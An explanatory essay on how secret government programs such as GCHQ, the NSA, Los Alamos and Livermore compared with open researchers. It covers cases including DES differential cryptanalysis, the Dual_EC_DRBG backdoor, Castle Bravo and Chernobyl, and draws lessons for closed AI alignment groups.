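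Researchers outside GCHQ did much more with public-key cryptography than GCHQ did, and Ellis may have admitted this to Diffie, who had heard rumors of the British work and visited him in 1982. In Singh's telling, Ellis said "you people did much more with it than we did". Ellis's classified memo, quoted by Bomgardner, does not include this remark. According to the memo, when Diffie asked how he had invented the idea, Ellis answered "that is what you did. Who said I did?" But Ellis had an obvious reason to leave an indiscretion out of the memo, and Diffie says Singh merged several visits into one, so the remark may come from another visit.

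### SOLILOQUY, a failure GCHQ published

CESG was much quicker to publish a later piece of work. Large quantum computers could break both RSA and Diffie and Hellman's key exchange, so cryptographers have been looking for replacements. In 2007 CESG proposed one called SOLILOQUY, with a public key of 3,000 to 10,000 bits, according to The Register (2014). Between 2010 and 2013 its researchers Peter Campbell, Michael Groves and Dan Shepherd developed a quantum attack on it. CESG abandoned the scheme, and in October 2014 the three described it and the attack in a public paper.

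SOLILOQUY uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The secret key is a short generator, an element whose multiples make up the whole lattice, much as the multiples of 3 make up the set 0, 3, −3, 6, −6 and so on. The public key describes the lattice without revealing the short generator. Each lattice also has many long generators, which are useless for decryption. The attack uses a quantum computer to find any generator, then an ordinary computer to turn it into the short one.

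The paper only sketched how to do this, and outside experts were skeptical. In *Soliloquy*, a post to a cryptography discussion group, Bernstein (2015) admits that he first dismissed a key assumption as silly. The cryptographer Oded Regev then pointed out that GCHQ had a plausible method for the shortening step. Chris Peikert replied in the same discussion that he and others had confirmed this step with some help from the GCHQ researchers. Regev, Peikert and two colleagues wrote up the shortening step in March 2015, and Jean-François Biasse and Fang Song laid out the quantum part about six months later. A GCHQ spokesperson told Quanta Magazine that the agency's evidence of an attack had been only strong enough to reject the scheme. The outsiders therefore worked out in detail an attack that GCHQ had good reason to suspect.

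They also found out what else the attack broke. Bernstein could see no relevant difference between SOLILOQUY and an encryption scheme that the academics Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren had presented in 2010. Peikert added a 2013 proposal by three other cryptographers to the list. Some people feared that all lattice cryptography might be in danger, but the attack did not work against the more widely studied schemes, which do not rely on a lattice with a short generator. Bernstein blamed the weakness on the type of number system that SOLILOQUY used, while Peikert thought the short generator mattered much more.

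So for at least several months, CESG knew of a serious problem with a kind of scheme that academics were still developing in public. The academic schemes were only research proposals, so the delay probably did little harm. A closed alignment group could easily end up in the same position with a safety method it has tried and rejected, because outsiders can reinvent bad ideas as well as good ones. If they build the method into a working AI system before the group warns them, the delay could do much more harm.

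## How far ahead were the NSA's mathematicians, and did the lead last?

Only a few people at GCHQ worked on public-key cryptography. Its American partner, the National Security Agency, employs hundreds of experts to break codes. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the agency claims to be the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States. If any closed group could have stayed ahead of the open literature for decades, it should have been the NSA.

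### Journals and summer schools behind a fence

The NSA runs private versions of the institutions that academics use. It started the classified *NSA Technical Journal* in 1956 so that its staff could publish for each other. It has its own learned society, the Crypto-Mathematics Institute. The nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses runs research centers for the agency in Princeton and La Jolla, where mathematicians with clearances work full time on the NSA's problems. Cleared professors join them for a summer program called SCAMP and then go back to their universities. Another summer program brings in talented undergraduates.

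These arrangements reduce some of the drawbacks of secrecy. Mathematicians who write classified papers have readers who can follow a proof, and visiting professors bring ideas from elsewhere. But the arrangements require a staff of hundreds and a steady supply of cleared visitors, so a private alignment group with twenty researchers could not copy them.

The agency's mathematicians can also read everything academics publish while keeping their own work secret. In *The Legacy of DES*, a 2004 essay on Schneier on Security, the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier gave this as one reason for the agency's lead. A closed group with this access should know at least as much as the public does, provided its members read and understand the literature, but it may know very little more. The arrangement also depends on other people continuing to publish. If every frontier lab kept its alignment research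 private, none would have an open literature to read.

### A standard with no explanation

In 1973 and 1974 the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked for an encryption method to protect unclassified government data. IBM sent the only serious proposal. After consulting the NSA, the bureau adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. Banks and other companies soon used it too. The bureau published the whole method but not the reasons behind its design.

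DES encrypts data in 64-bit blocks with a 56-bit key. It splits each block into two halves and repeats the same steps for sixteen rounds.

1. It takes one half and mixes it with 48 bits of the key.
2. It feeds the result into eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four.
3. It shuffles the 32 bits that come out, mixes them into the other half, and swaps the roles of the two halves.

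"Mixing" here means XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The S-boxes are essential because everything else in DES is linear, and if they were linear too, an attacker could find the key by simple algebra. But outsiders could see only eight tables of apparently arbitrary numbers that the NSA had helped approve.

### How differential cryptanalysis works

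Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, finally explained the tables in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994). IBM had built them to resist differential cryptanalysis, a way of finding a key by encrypting pairs of related messages. The attacker must be able to choose messages and get the target's machine to encrypt them.

An attacker can't follow a single message through DES, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box. The attacker instead follows the difference between two messages, because the key cancels out. Suppose six bits of the first message are 001001 and the same six bits of the second are 111101. Their difference, computed with XOR (⊕), is 110100. If the key bits are 011010, mixing them in gives 010011 and 100111, and the XOR of those is still 110100. This works for any key, since (*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*, so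 the attacker knows the difference going into the S-box without knowing the key.

Next he needs to guess the output difference. Thirty-two pairs of six-bit inputs have an XOR of 110100. If the S-box spread these pairs evenly, each of the 16 possible output differences would come from two pairs. In the first DES S-box, only eight output differences occur, and one of them, 0010, comes from eight of the 32 pairs. The attacker can therefore guess 0010 and be right a quarter of the time.

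The attacker's guess about the difference between one round's outputs gives him the next round's input difference, so he can chain guesses into a pattern that runs through the whole cipher. The chance that the whole pattern holds is roughly the product of the chances at each S-box. An S-box whose two inputs are identical doesn't lower that chance, because its outputs are identical too. He then encrypts an enormous number of pairs with the right starting difference and looks for pairs whose encrypted versions differ as the pattern predicts.

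The attacker can use such a pair to find key bits in the last round. He can work out from the encrypted text which message bits went into the S-boxes, and from the pattern what the output difference was. Suppose the message bits are the ones above and the output difference is 0100. Only one pair of inputs to the first S-box, 010011 and 100111, produces that difference. The six key bits must therefore be 001001 ⊕ 010011 = 011010, or 001001 ⊕ 100111 = 101110. One pair of messages has cut 64 possibilities to two, and the attacker can use pairs with another difference to decide between them. Some pairs fit the pattern by chance and give wrong keys, so he counts which key comes up most often.

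IBM's design rules make good patterns rare. For any input difference, at most eight of the 32 pairs may give the same output difference, so every S-box that receives a difference multiplies the pattern's chance by at most a quarter. Changing one input bit must change at least two output bits, and the shuffle sends each S-box's four output bits to six different S-boxes in the next round. A small difference therefore spreads quickly to more S-boxes. Coppersmith aims to show in his paper that an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round receive a difference. An attacker can get around the first and last few rounds, but at that average, about 19 S-boxes receive a difference over the remaining twelve, which limits the pattern's chance to at most (1/4)¹⁹, or about one in 275 billion.

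Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the Israeli cryptographers who published the attack, needed about 2⁴⁷ (well over 100 trillion) chosen messages to break DES. A machine encrypting a million messages a second would take more than four years to produce them. Trying all 2⁵⁶ keys takes more operations, but Coppersmith points out that the comparison is misleading because an attacker can try keys on his own computers, whereas the chosen messages have to go through a machine that holds the secret key. The unexplained tables in DES, called S-boxes, made it much stronger. Biham and Shamir calculated that a version with random S-boxes could be broken with about 2²¹ chosen messages, or two million.

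### Who knew, and when?

IBM's team was about sixteen years ahead of the open literature on differential cryptanalysis. It knew about the technique by 1974 and called it the "T attack". Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against a cipher other than DES in 1988. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without revealing the method, and Sean Murphy, Biham and Shamir published papers on the technique starting in 1990.

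Coppersmith says little about what the NSA knew. He reports that after discussions with the agency, the designers decided that explaining their rules would reveal the technique, which works against many ciphers, and so reduce the United States' advantage over other countries. The agency evidently understood the technique well enough by the mid-1970s to want it kept quiet. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) found that the NSA "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes. It also recorded IBM's explanation that the agency's tests had turned up sensitive information, which the agency asked IBM not to discuss. In his 2001 book *Crypto*, the journalist Steven Levy reports that IBM's researchers found the attack themselves. The date when the NSA first found it is still not public.

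Schneier concluded in 2004 that the NSA had been two decades ahead in the 1970s, because academics took that long to see that its changes had improved DES. Counting from 1974, the gap was closer to sixteen years, although the agency may have known long before then. The gap was also long because few people were looking. Academic cryptography barely existed when DES appeared, and by Schneier's account the first academic cryptographers learned their trade by trying to break it. If Levy is right, a small commercial team found the NSA's secret within a few years of starting to design ciphers. The lead lasted partly because that team agreed to say nothing.

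### The shorter key

The NSA strengthened DES against clever attacks but weakened it against brute force, which means trying every key. According to an internal NSA history, declassified in 2009 and described by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. The NSA and IBM compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the work, so the change from 64 to 56 made a brute-force search 256 times easier.

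In 1979 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, publicly called the charge that the agency had tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false". He later acknowledged that the aim had been to protect people and companies from competitors, but not from a country determined to break the code. That aim explains what the agency did, because a mathematical shortcut would have helped anybody who discovered it, but in the 1970s only a rich government could have afforded a machine to try 2⁵⁶ keys.

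The outsiders who objected to the DES key length correctly identified the danger. At a government workshop in 1976, one scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every key within a day. Most participants expected the search to take at least six months. Most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted thought DES would be adequate for at least five to ten years, and it was. In 1998 a $220,000 machine found a DES key in a few days.

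### How outsiders caught up

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published another attack on DES, linear cryptanalysis, which doesn't need pairs of messages. The attacker looks for a combination of message bits and encrypted bits that matches some combination of key bits slightly more or less than half the time. Over enough messages, this imbalance reveals the key bits. In 1994 Matsui recovered a DES key from 2⁴³ messages, using twelve workstations for 50 days. The attack needs about a sixteenth as many messages as differential cryptanalysis, and the attacker only has to know the messages, not choose them.

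The weak point was the fifth S-box. The XOR of its four output bits equals the second input bit for only 12 of the 64 possible inputs, when about 32 would be normal. Shamir had pointed this out in 1985, but nobody had turned it into an attack on the full cipher. IBM's rules required that no single output bit come close to a linear function of the inputs, but did not cover combinations of output bits, which suggests that the designers had not thought of Matsui's attack. If the NSA was honest when it certified that DES was, to the best of its knowledge, free of mathematical weaknesses, it had not thought of the attack by then either.

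The gap was much shorter for SHA, a hash function that the NSA designed and NIST published in 1993. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, in this case 160 bits long. Finding a collision, or two files with the same fingerprint, should be practically impossible because trial and error would take about 2⁸⁰ attempts. In 1995 the NSA replaced SHA with SHA-1, which has one small extra step, and said only that this corrected a flaw. In 1998 Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack that could find collisions in the original SHA in about 2⁶¹ steps but did not work on SHA-1. Outsiders had taken about three years to find what the agency knew. Schneier's essay dates their discovery to 1999, which makes the gap four years.

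SHA-1 had flaws too. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu showed how to find a collision in about 2⁶⁹ steps, and in 2017 researchers at Google and a Dutch institute produced two real files with the same fingerprint. When the first signs of trouble appeared in 2004, Schneier thought the NSA had not known about them, and guessed that academics were now "just a couple of years behind". Nobody outside the agency can check this, but it is plausible, because the NSA had just repaired one flaw in its own design and had good reason to repair any others it knew about, since SHA-1 was meant to protect American government data.

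Government codebreakers still had methods of their own. In 2012 security companies discovered Flame, a spying program that *The Washington Post* attributed to the United States and Israel. It used a collision in MD5, an older hash function, to pass itself off as Microsoft software. The Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens found that its makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack. But in 2007 academics had published their own way of producing the same kind of collision, so the secret variant probably did not put its makers years ahead.

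### What held up in Clipper and Skipjack

In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government held a copy of every chip's key. The NSA designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it classified. Officials let five outside cryptographers examine the cipher, and the five reported no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut for breaking it.

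The system around the cipher failed first. Each Clipper call carried an extra field that let the police recover the key, and the receiving chip would not work unless a 16-bit checksum in the field was correct. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then at AT&T, saw that a user could try random fields until one passed. There are only 65,536 possible checksums, so this took less than an hour on average. The user could then use NSA encryption without letting the police recover the key. The public and industry had also fiercely opposed Clipper, and the government soon gave it up.

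Skipjack did better. The NSA declassified it in 1998, and within months Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov had an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds. The attack does not extend to the full cipher, whose main weakness today is its short 80-bit key. A blog post, *Why openness is best*, quotes Schneier as saying that every system he can think of that was developed in secret turned out to have flaws, including Skipjack and Clipper. That is too harsh on Skipjack, though fair to Clipper. The one-round margin looks alarming, but the designers may have known exactly how many rounds they needed. Outsiders can't judge whether they did without seeing their reasons.

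### What the silence cost in trust

The NSA's silence about DES led many people to suspect a trap door, a hidden weakness that only the agency could use. The Senate committee investigated and concluded in 1978 that the agency had not tampered with the design. But the full study was classified, so skeptics could not check its conclusion. The S-boxes in fact contained a hidden strength, but this was not proven until the 1990s.

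The agency was just as silent about Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST published as a standard in 2006 for generating the random numbers that other systems use as keys. The standard contains two points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, which the NSA supplied without explaining how it had chosen them. The generator keeps a secret number, *s*. It multiplies *Q* by *s* to get its output, and *P* by *s* to get its next secret number. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that anyone who had picked a number *d* and set *P* = *d* × *Q* could predict all later output from a single output. Multiplying that output, *s* × *Q*, by *d* produces *s* × *P*, which gives the next secret number. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can recover them with about 65,000 guesses.

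In 2013 *The New York Times* reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, pointed to a deliberate back door. NIST then told people to stop using the generator, and withdrew it in 2014. Nobody has proved publicly that the NSA holds *d*. In 2015 the network company Juniper discovered unauthorized code in its firewalls, and outside researchers found that an intruder had replaced the company's *Q* with a different one, presumably to exploit the weakness.

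In both cases, outsiders saw unexplained numbers that the NSA would not discuss. The numbers strengthened one standard and probably left the other with no protection against the NSA. An AI developer that declares a model safe but withholds its tests asks the public for the same kind of trust.

Designers can sometimes remove suspicion, without revealing anything secret, by generating their numbers with a public method, such as taking them from the digits of pi. This would have worked for *Q*, but not for the DES S-boxes, which were strong because IBM had chosen them carefully.

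### Trying to restrain the academics

The NSA also tried to slow the growth of open research on cryptography. Its internal history records that it regarded Diffie and Hellman's method as classified, though it accepted that they had found it without secret help. In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's work, warning that articles on cryptography might break arms export laws. He did not mention his employer. The Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own.

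Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman that he could legally go on publishing, but warned that if the courts disagreed, Hellman himself could go to jail. That October Hellman presented his students' papers at a conference, because a prosecution would have been harder on them than on a tenured professor. Nothing happened to him. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, one from a professor in Wisconsin, and lifted both after protests.

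Inman tried to get a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, but his bill was "dead on arrival", according to the NSA's history. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials instead recommended that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication, and many did. Corrigan-Gibbs writes that the system lasted about a decade, until cryptography had too many uses for it to continue.

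The agency had more influence through funding than through threats. It reviewed cryptography proposals for the National Science Foundation, which in 1979 sent it an application from Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA. The NSA offered to fund the work instead. Adleman protested, fearing that his work would be classified, and eventually got his grant from the foundation. The Senate committee had found no evidence that the agency pressed the foundation to reject proposals. But the agency's own history expresses regret that the NSA missed the threat in the proposal that won funding for Ron Rivest's work on RSA, because the wording was so general.

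The NSA lost less intelligence than Inman and the agency had expected, because foreign governments and companies were slow to adopt good encryption. Inman later said that, given the choice again, he would want to know how quickly the new systems could protect companies' secrets as well as the government's.

### The disclosures of late 2026

Mathematicians outside the NSA now have AI systems to help them. In late 2026 these systems produced two sets of results about codes. Anthropic published one set, and the US government is keeping the other secret.

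The published results concern lattices, the grids of points that SOLILOQUY used. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the new American standards meant to withstand quantum computers, are also based on lattices. Anthropic sent its findings to several outside experts on 16 November and published them two weeks later with the experts' verdict, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main finding is a quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. The work required grows roughly as *n* raised to the power log *n*, where *n* is one measure of the lattice's size, and this growth is far slower than anyone had expected.

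The experts explained that this does not break the standards, because even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the attack to work on the smallest versions. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding more components, and the attack works poorly against that design. But the experts expect the attack to improve, and they advised people to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can, and combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. They also asked AI companies to report their failed attacks and how much effort went into them. Users could learn from these reports which systems have survived a serious attack. Codebreaking agencies rarely publish such information.

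Two days later the NSA, the White House cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA announced in *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* (2026) that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the algorithms. The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to new encryption. In its guidance, the agency tells them to remove several widely used methods but does not say that anyone has broken these, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's papers, and said it had learned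 of the discovery through classified channels.

Officials have a good reason to withhold the details, because others could use the attack before the vulnerable systems are replaced. But banks and software companies have to decide what to replace first, and they are working from rumors. Soghoian collected some of these, none of them confirmed. One respected programmer inferred from the NSA's guidance that the attack works on ordinary computers against 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet. Schneier had heard from a source he trusts that one such curve was "broken", a word cryptographers use more loosely than other people do. A former NSA official thought everyone was reading too much into the advisories.

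The NSA is asking people to abandon algorithms for reasons it won't give, so its past makes the warning harder to believe. Soghoian calls it "a generally mistrusted agency". Users don't have to rely on the NSA's word, because the review group recommended the same move and published its reasons.

Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weakness and was exploiting it. AI companies have either caught up with the agency or found something important that it missed. The NSA does not have this knowledge to itself, and it is now trying to control the people who found it. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, describes rules under consideration that would require clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and give the agency a first look at important findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused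 such research at the NSA's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions.

The proposed rules go further than anything the NSA achieved between 1977 and 1981, and would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s. They may also do more harm than good. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those figures are right, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of the lead. The pause also affects defenders, because the paused researchers could have been testing the algorithms that everyone is now rushing to adopt. Another source said some foreign cryptographers might see their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

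## Do secret programs catch their own mistakes?

The NSA found the flaw in its hash function SHA about three years before outsiders did, but an outsider found a flaw in its Clipper chip. Secret organizations evidently catch some of their mistakes and miss others. A mistake gets corrected only if someone can see it and has a reason to report it, and the report reaches people who can act on it. Five cases from weapons research, nuclear power and intelligence show how this process can succeed or fail. All five eventually became public, so they reveal little about mistakes that are still secret or that insiders fixed quietly.

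### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 Edward Teller asked his fellow theorists in Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb fused enough of them, the heat might make their neighbors fuse too, and the reaction would spread around the world. Hans Bethe estimated that this was very unlikely. Decades later, in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, he called the idea "such absolute nonsense".

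Robert Oppenheimer took the possibility that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere seriously enough to go to Michigan and discuss it with Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) retells Compton's account, in which the two men decided that they needed more experiments to rule it out. Nobody had measured the relevant reactions by the first test in July 1945, so the physicists relied on theory when they went ahead. James Conant, who was watching, had expected a quick flash. When the light continued, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

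A year later Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a classified report. Fusion can spread through the air only if it produces energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. They calculated a "safety factor", the ratio of energy lost to energy produced, at a range of temperatures. Since they had no measurements, they made the very pessimistic assumption that two nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch. The safety factor still stayed above 1. It fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, but an atomic explosion heats the air to only a few million. They ended the report by calling for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

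Oak Ridge built an accelerator in the early 1950s to make the measurements. For security reasons, officials did not directly tell Alexander Zucker and the other experimenters what the measurements were for. The results showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. Compartmentalization had harmed the wartime work on plutonium purity, but it did no harm here because Zucker could measure a reaction without knowing why the measurement was needed.

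The physicists who could find an error in the calculation had a strong reason to report it, since they would have died with everyone else. But they also wanted to test the bomb, and they tested it before they had the data. In 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who did not work on nuclear physics, raised a similar worry about exploding a bomb under water. He told Bethe that, to an outsider, the argument for taking even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. Although Bridgman was wrong about the physics, he was right to expect stronger proof. His letter reached General Groves, but it isn't clear that it changed anything.

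### Two errors at Castle Bravo

Castle Bravo, the American test that gave Soviet physicists their decisive hint about the hydrogen bomb, took place at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The designers at Los Alamos had predicted 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation, according to *Castle Bravo*, a government history of the test by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013).

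The usual explanation for the high yield is that the designers overlooked a reaction in the fuel. The lithium in Bravo's fuel was 40 percent lithium-6 and the rest lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it makes tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as useless, but a fast neutron can also make tritium from it and leave a neutron free to cause another reaction. Versions of this story appear in Brookings' *Castle Bravo* and in many other places. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about lawsuits over the risks of particle colliders, uses it as a warning that a safety calculation can leave out something important.

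The story is false. In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, Bates and Chadwick (2024) report that lithium-7 contributed little to the explosion, according to modern calculations at Los Alamos. They asked Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, to check, and Peter Rambo got similar results with Livermore's own codes. The story was plausible because physicists had underestimated the reaction, though the mistake had little effect on the yield. A paper published on the day of the test estimated the chance of making tritium from lithium-7 at 50 millibarns, the unit physicists use for how likely a reaction is, but that estimate covered only part of the process. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate of 325 millibarns, close to the modern value.

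Nobody knows what caused the discrepancy. Bates and Chadwick suspect the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, but few documents survive to show how the designers resolved it, and the cause may never be known.

For decades, only people with access to nuclear weapons codes could have checked the lithium story, and they had little reason to. The bomb had worked, designers could learn what they needed from later tests, and the story embarrassed nobody. Scholars who wanted to learn from the mistake didn't have access to the codes. Nobody published a correction for seventy years, and the story had spread through internal Los Alamos documents as well as popular books.

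The yield was less of a surprise than it usually sounds. William Ogle, who led the scientific group at the test site, pressed Los Alamos to estimate the largest yield the bomb could produce. On 18 February the designers sent him an upper limit that allowed for 15 megatons. Ogle had already told his staff to plan for an even larger explosion when deciding how far away to keep people and aircraft. This allowed for an error by the designers without Ogle having to find it, and Kunkle and Ristvet think it may have saved lives.

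The error that hurt the islanders was in the fallout forecast, which took too little account of radioactive debris from the head of the mushroom cloud, high in the stratosphere. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this debris would have contaminated the islands even at the predicted yield, because a later 7-megaton test produced a cloud of similar height. The planners had very little evidence to work from. One pretest study scaled up the fallout from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada, almost 14,000 times smaller than Bravo, and the planners had little confidence in it.

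On 31 March Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had shifted unexpectedly. Nine days later the commanders of the test sent his agency a message saying that the real winds had differed only slightly from the forecast. In their own memorandum, they put the difference at about 10 degrees at the important heights. The weather officers pushed hard for a correction because Strauss had in effect blamed them. They had the evidence and quickly won the argument within the organization, but the public went on hearing about the shifting wind for decades. This account comes from Kunkle, who worked for Los Alamos, and Ristvet, who worked for a defense agency. Neither was disinterested, but they support it with dated messages from 1954 and admit that the forecasters got the fallout wrong.

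### Livermore's X-ray laser

In the 1980s Livermore tried to build a weapon that would use a nuclear explosion in space to power X-ray beams that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The scientists tested it underground in Nevada and estimated the beam's brightness from the glow it produced in beryllium mirrors. But radiation could also make impurities in the mirrors glow, which made the beam look brighter than it was. Critics at Los Alamos pointed this out, and some physicists at Livermore had doubts too. In December 1985 Livermore ran a test with better detectors and found that the beam was much weaker than its supporters had believed.

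Teller, who had helped found Livermore, had meanwhile been telling officials in Washington something different. In December 1983 he wrote to President Reagan's science adviser that the X-ray laser was entering its engineering phase. A year later he sent even more ambitious claims to the president's national security adviser and an arms control negotiator. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's nuclear weapons work, thought both accounts were badly misleading and drafted letters to correct them, but the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, would not let him send them. William Broad, a *New York Times* reporter, tells the story in his 1992 book *Teller's War*.

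Woodruff gave up his post in October 1985 and ended up in a much less important job. He filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran the laboratory, and documents from the dispute reached the newspapers in 1987. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reviewed the accuracy of the claims in 1988, more than four years after Teller's first letter about the weapon, which Livermore never got to work.

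Rivalry between the laboratories helped expose the measurement problem within about two years. The critics at Los Alamos had their own budget, so Livermore's management could not punish them for speaking up. Woodruff knew at least as much but worked for the man who stopped his letters. Classification also made it illegal for him to take the technical details to a journal or an outside expert.

### The control rods at Chernobyl

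The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a type whose emergency shutdown system could briefly increase the reactor's power. *INSAG-7*, a 1992 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, describes the flaw. Operators control a reactor by moving neutron-absorbing rods in and out of the core. Most RBMK rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with water above and below it. As the rod started back down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part arrived. This mattered little with a few rods, but it was very dangerous when almost all of them were lowered together after being pulled out.

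Engineers observed the effect in 1983, while starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. The reactor's designers informed other plants and promised changes, but they had not modified the rods at Chernobyl by 1986. The operating instructions didn't make the danger plain. Many experts apparently believed the effect would matter only in conditions that could never arise. On the night of the accident, the operators withdrew nearly all the rods for a test and then pressed the emergency shutdown button.

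The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere had both the knowledge and the motive to speak, but at Chernobyl these belonged to different people. The operators had every reason to care about the reactor's flaw but did not understand it. The designers understood it but would have had to admit that a reactor already in service was unsafe. The scientific leader of the RBMK project, Anatoly Aleksandrov, was also president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, so a scientist who complained would have been accusing one of the most powerful people in his profession.

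Soviet officials mostly blamed the operators when they explained the accident to foreign experts in August 1986, and the agency's safety advisers largely accepted this in their first report. The advisers didn't shift much of the blame to the design until 1992. So the rods were changed only after almost three years and the accident, and correcting the international account took another six years.

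Secrecy is only part of the explanation, because something similar happened in the American nuclear industry, where the work wasn't classified. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, shut off the emergency cooling water. In early 1978 an engineer at the company that built the reactor warned that this could be disastrous under other conditions and asked for new instructions for operators. The company had not sent them when operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake in March 1979. But the American investigators could publish the engineer's memo within months of the accident.

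### Twenty years of remote viewing

From 1972 to 1995, American intelligence agencies paid for research on remote viewing, the supposed ability to describe a distant place by psychic means. They also employed viewers to look for hostages, submarines and secret buildings. The program cost about $20 million.

In 1995 the CIA hired the American Institutes for Research, a nonprofit, to evaluate the program. Two outside experts reviewed the laboratory experiments. Jessica Utts, a statistician, thought the results demonstrated a real psychic effect. Ray Hyman, a psychologist, agreed that they were too good to be explained by chance but saw no proof that the cause was psychic. He objected, among other things, that the program's own director had judged how well the descriptions matched the targets. The evaluators also found no case in which the work had guided an intelligence operation. The government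 closed the program that year.

The researchers had little reason to prove themselves wrong, and the officers who received their reports could ignore them. The program was also so cheap by military standards that no rival had much to gain by attacking it.

The same research group had published some of its early experiments in *Nature* in 1974. Four years later David Marks and Richard Kammann, psychologists in New Zealand with no access to the program, showed in the same journal that a related series had a serious flaw. The transcripts contained clues, such as references to earlier sessions, that could have helped the judges match them to the right places. The secret work continued for another seventeen years. Openness did not settle the wider argument, though, since parapsychologists still publish positive results and Utts had read the criticisms.

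### Rivals, cleared reviewers and secret journals

Secret programs have built substitutes for open criticism, and the best is probably a rival laboratory. Two weapons laboratories with separate codes can check each other's calculations without revealing them to anyone else. But a rival will not look for errors that nobody gains by exposing. Livermore did not correct the lithium story for seventy years, and Bruce Tarter, a former director, repeated it in his history of the laboratory.

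Another substitute is the cleared reviewer, an expert who is allowed to see a project's secrets but doesn't work for it. Since 1960 the American government has used JASON, a group of a few dozen scientists, mostly professors, who spend part of each summer on classified problems. In 2006 JASON reviewed research at Los Alamos and Livermore on how long the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons last. Planners had been assuming 45 to 60 years. JASON concluded that most types would last at least a century, which weakened the case for building an expensive new factory to make replacements.

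JASON's members can be blunt because they have secure jobs elsewhere and choose new members themselves. When DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to add its own candidates in 2002, the group refused and lost its contract. Another Pentagon office took over as its sponsor. The Pentagon dropped JASON again in 2019, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons became its sponsor. The group survived both times because it had more than one potential customer, unlike a reviewer hired by a single AI company.

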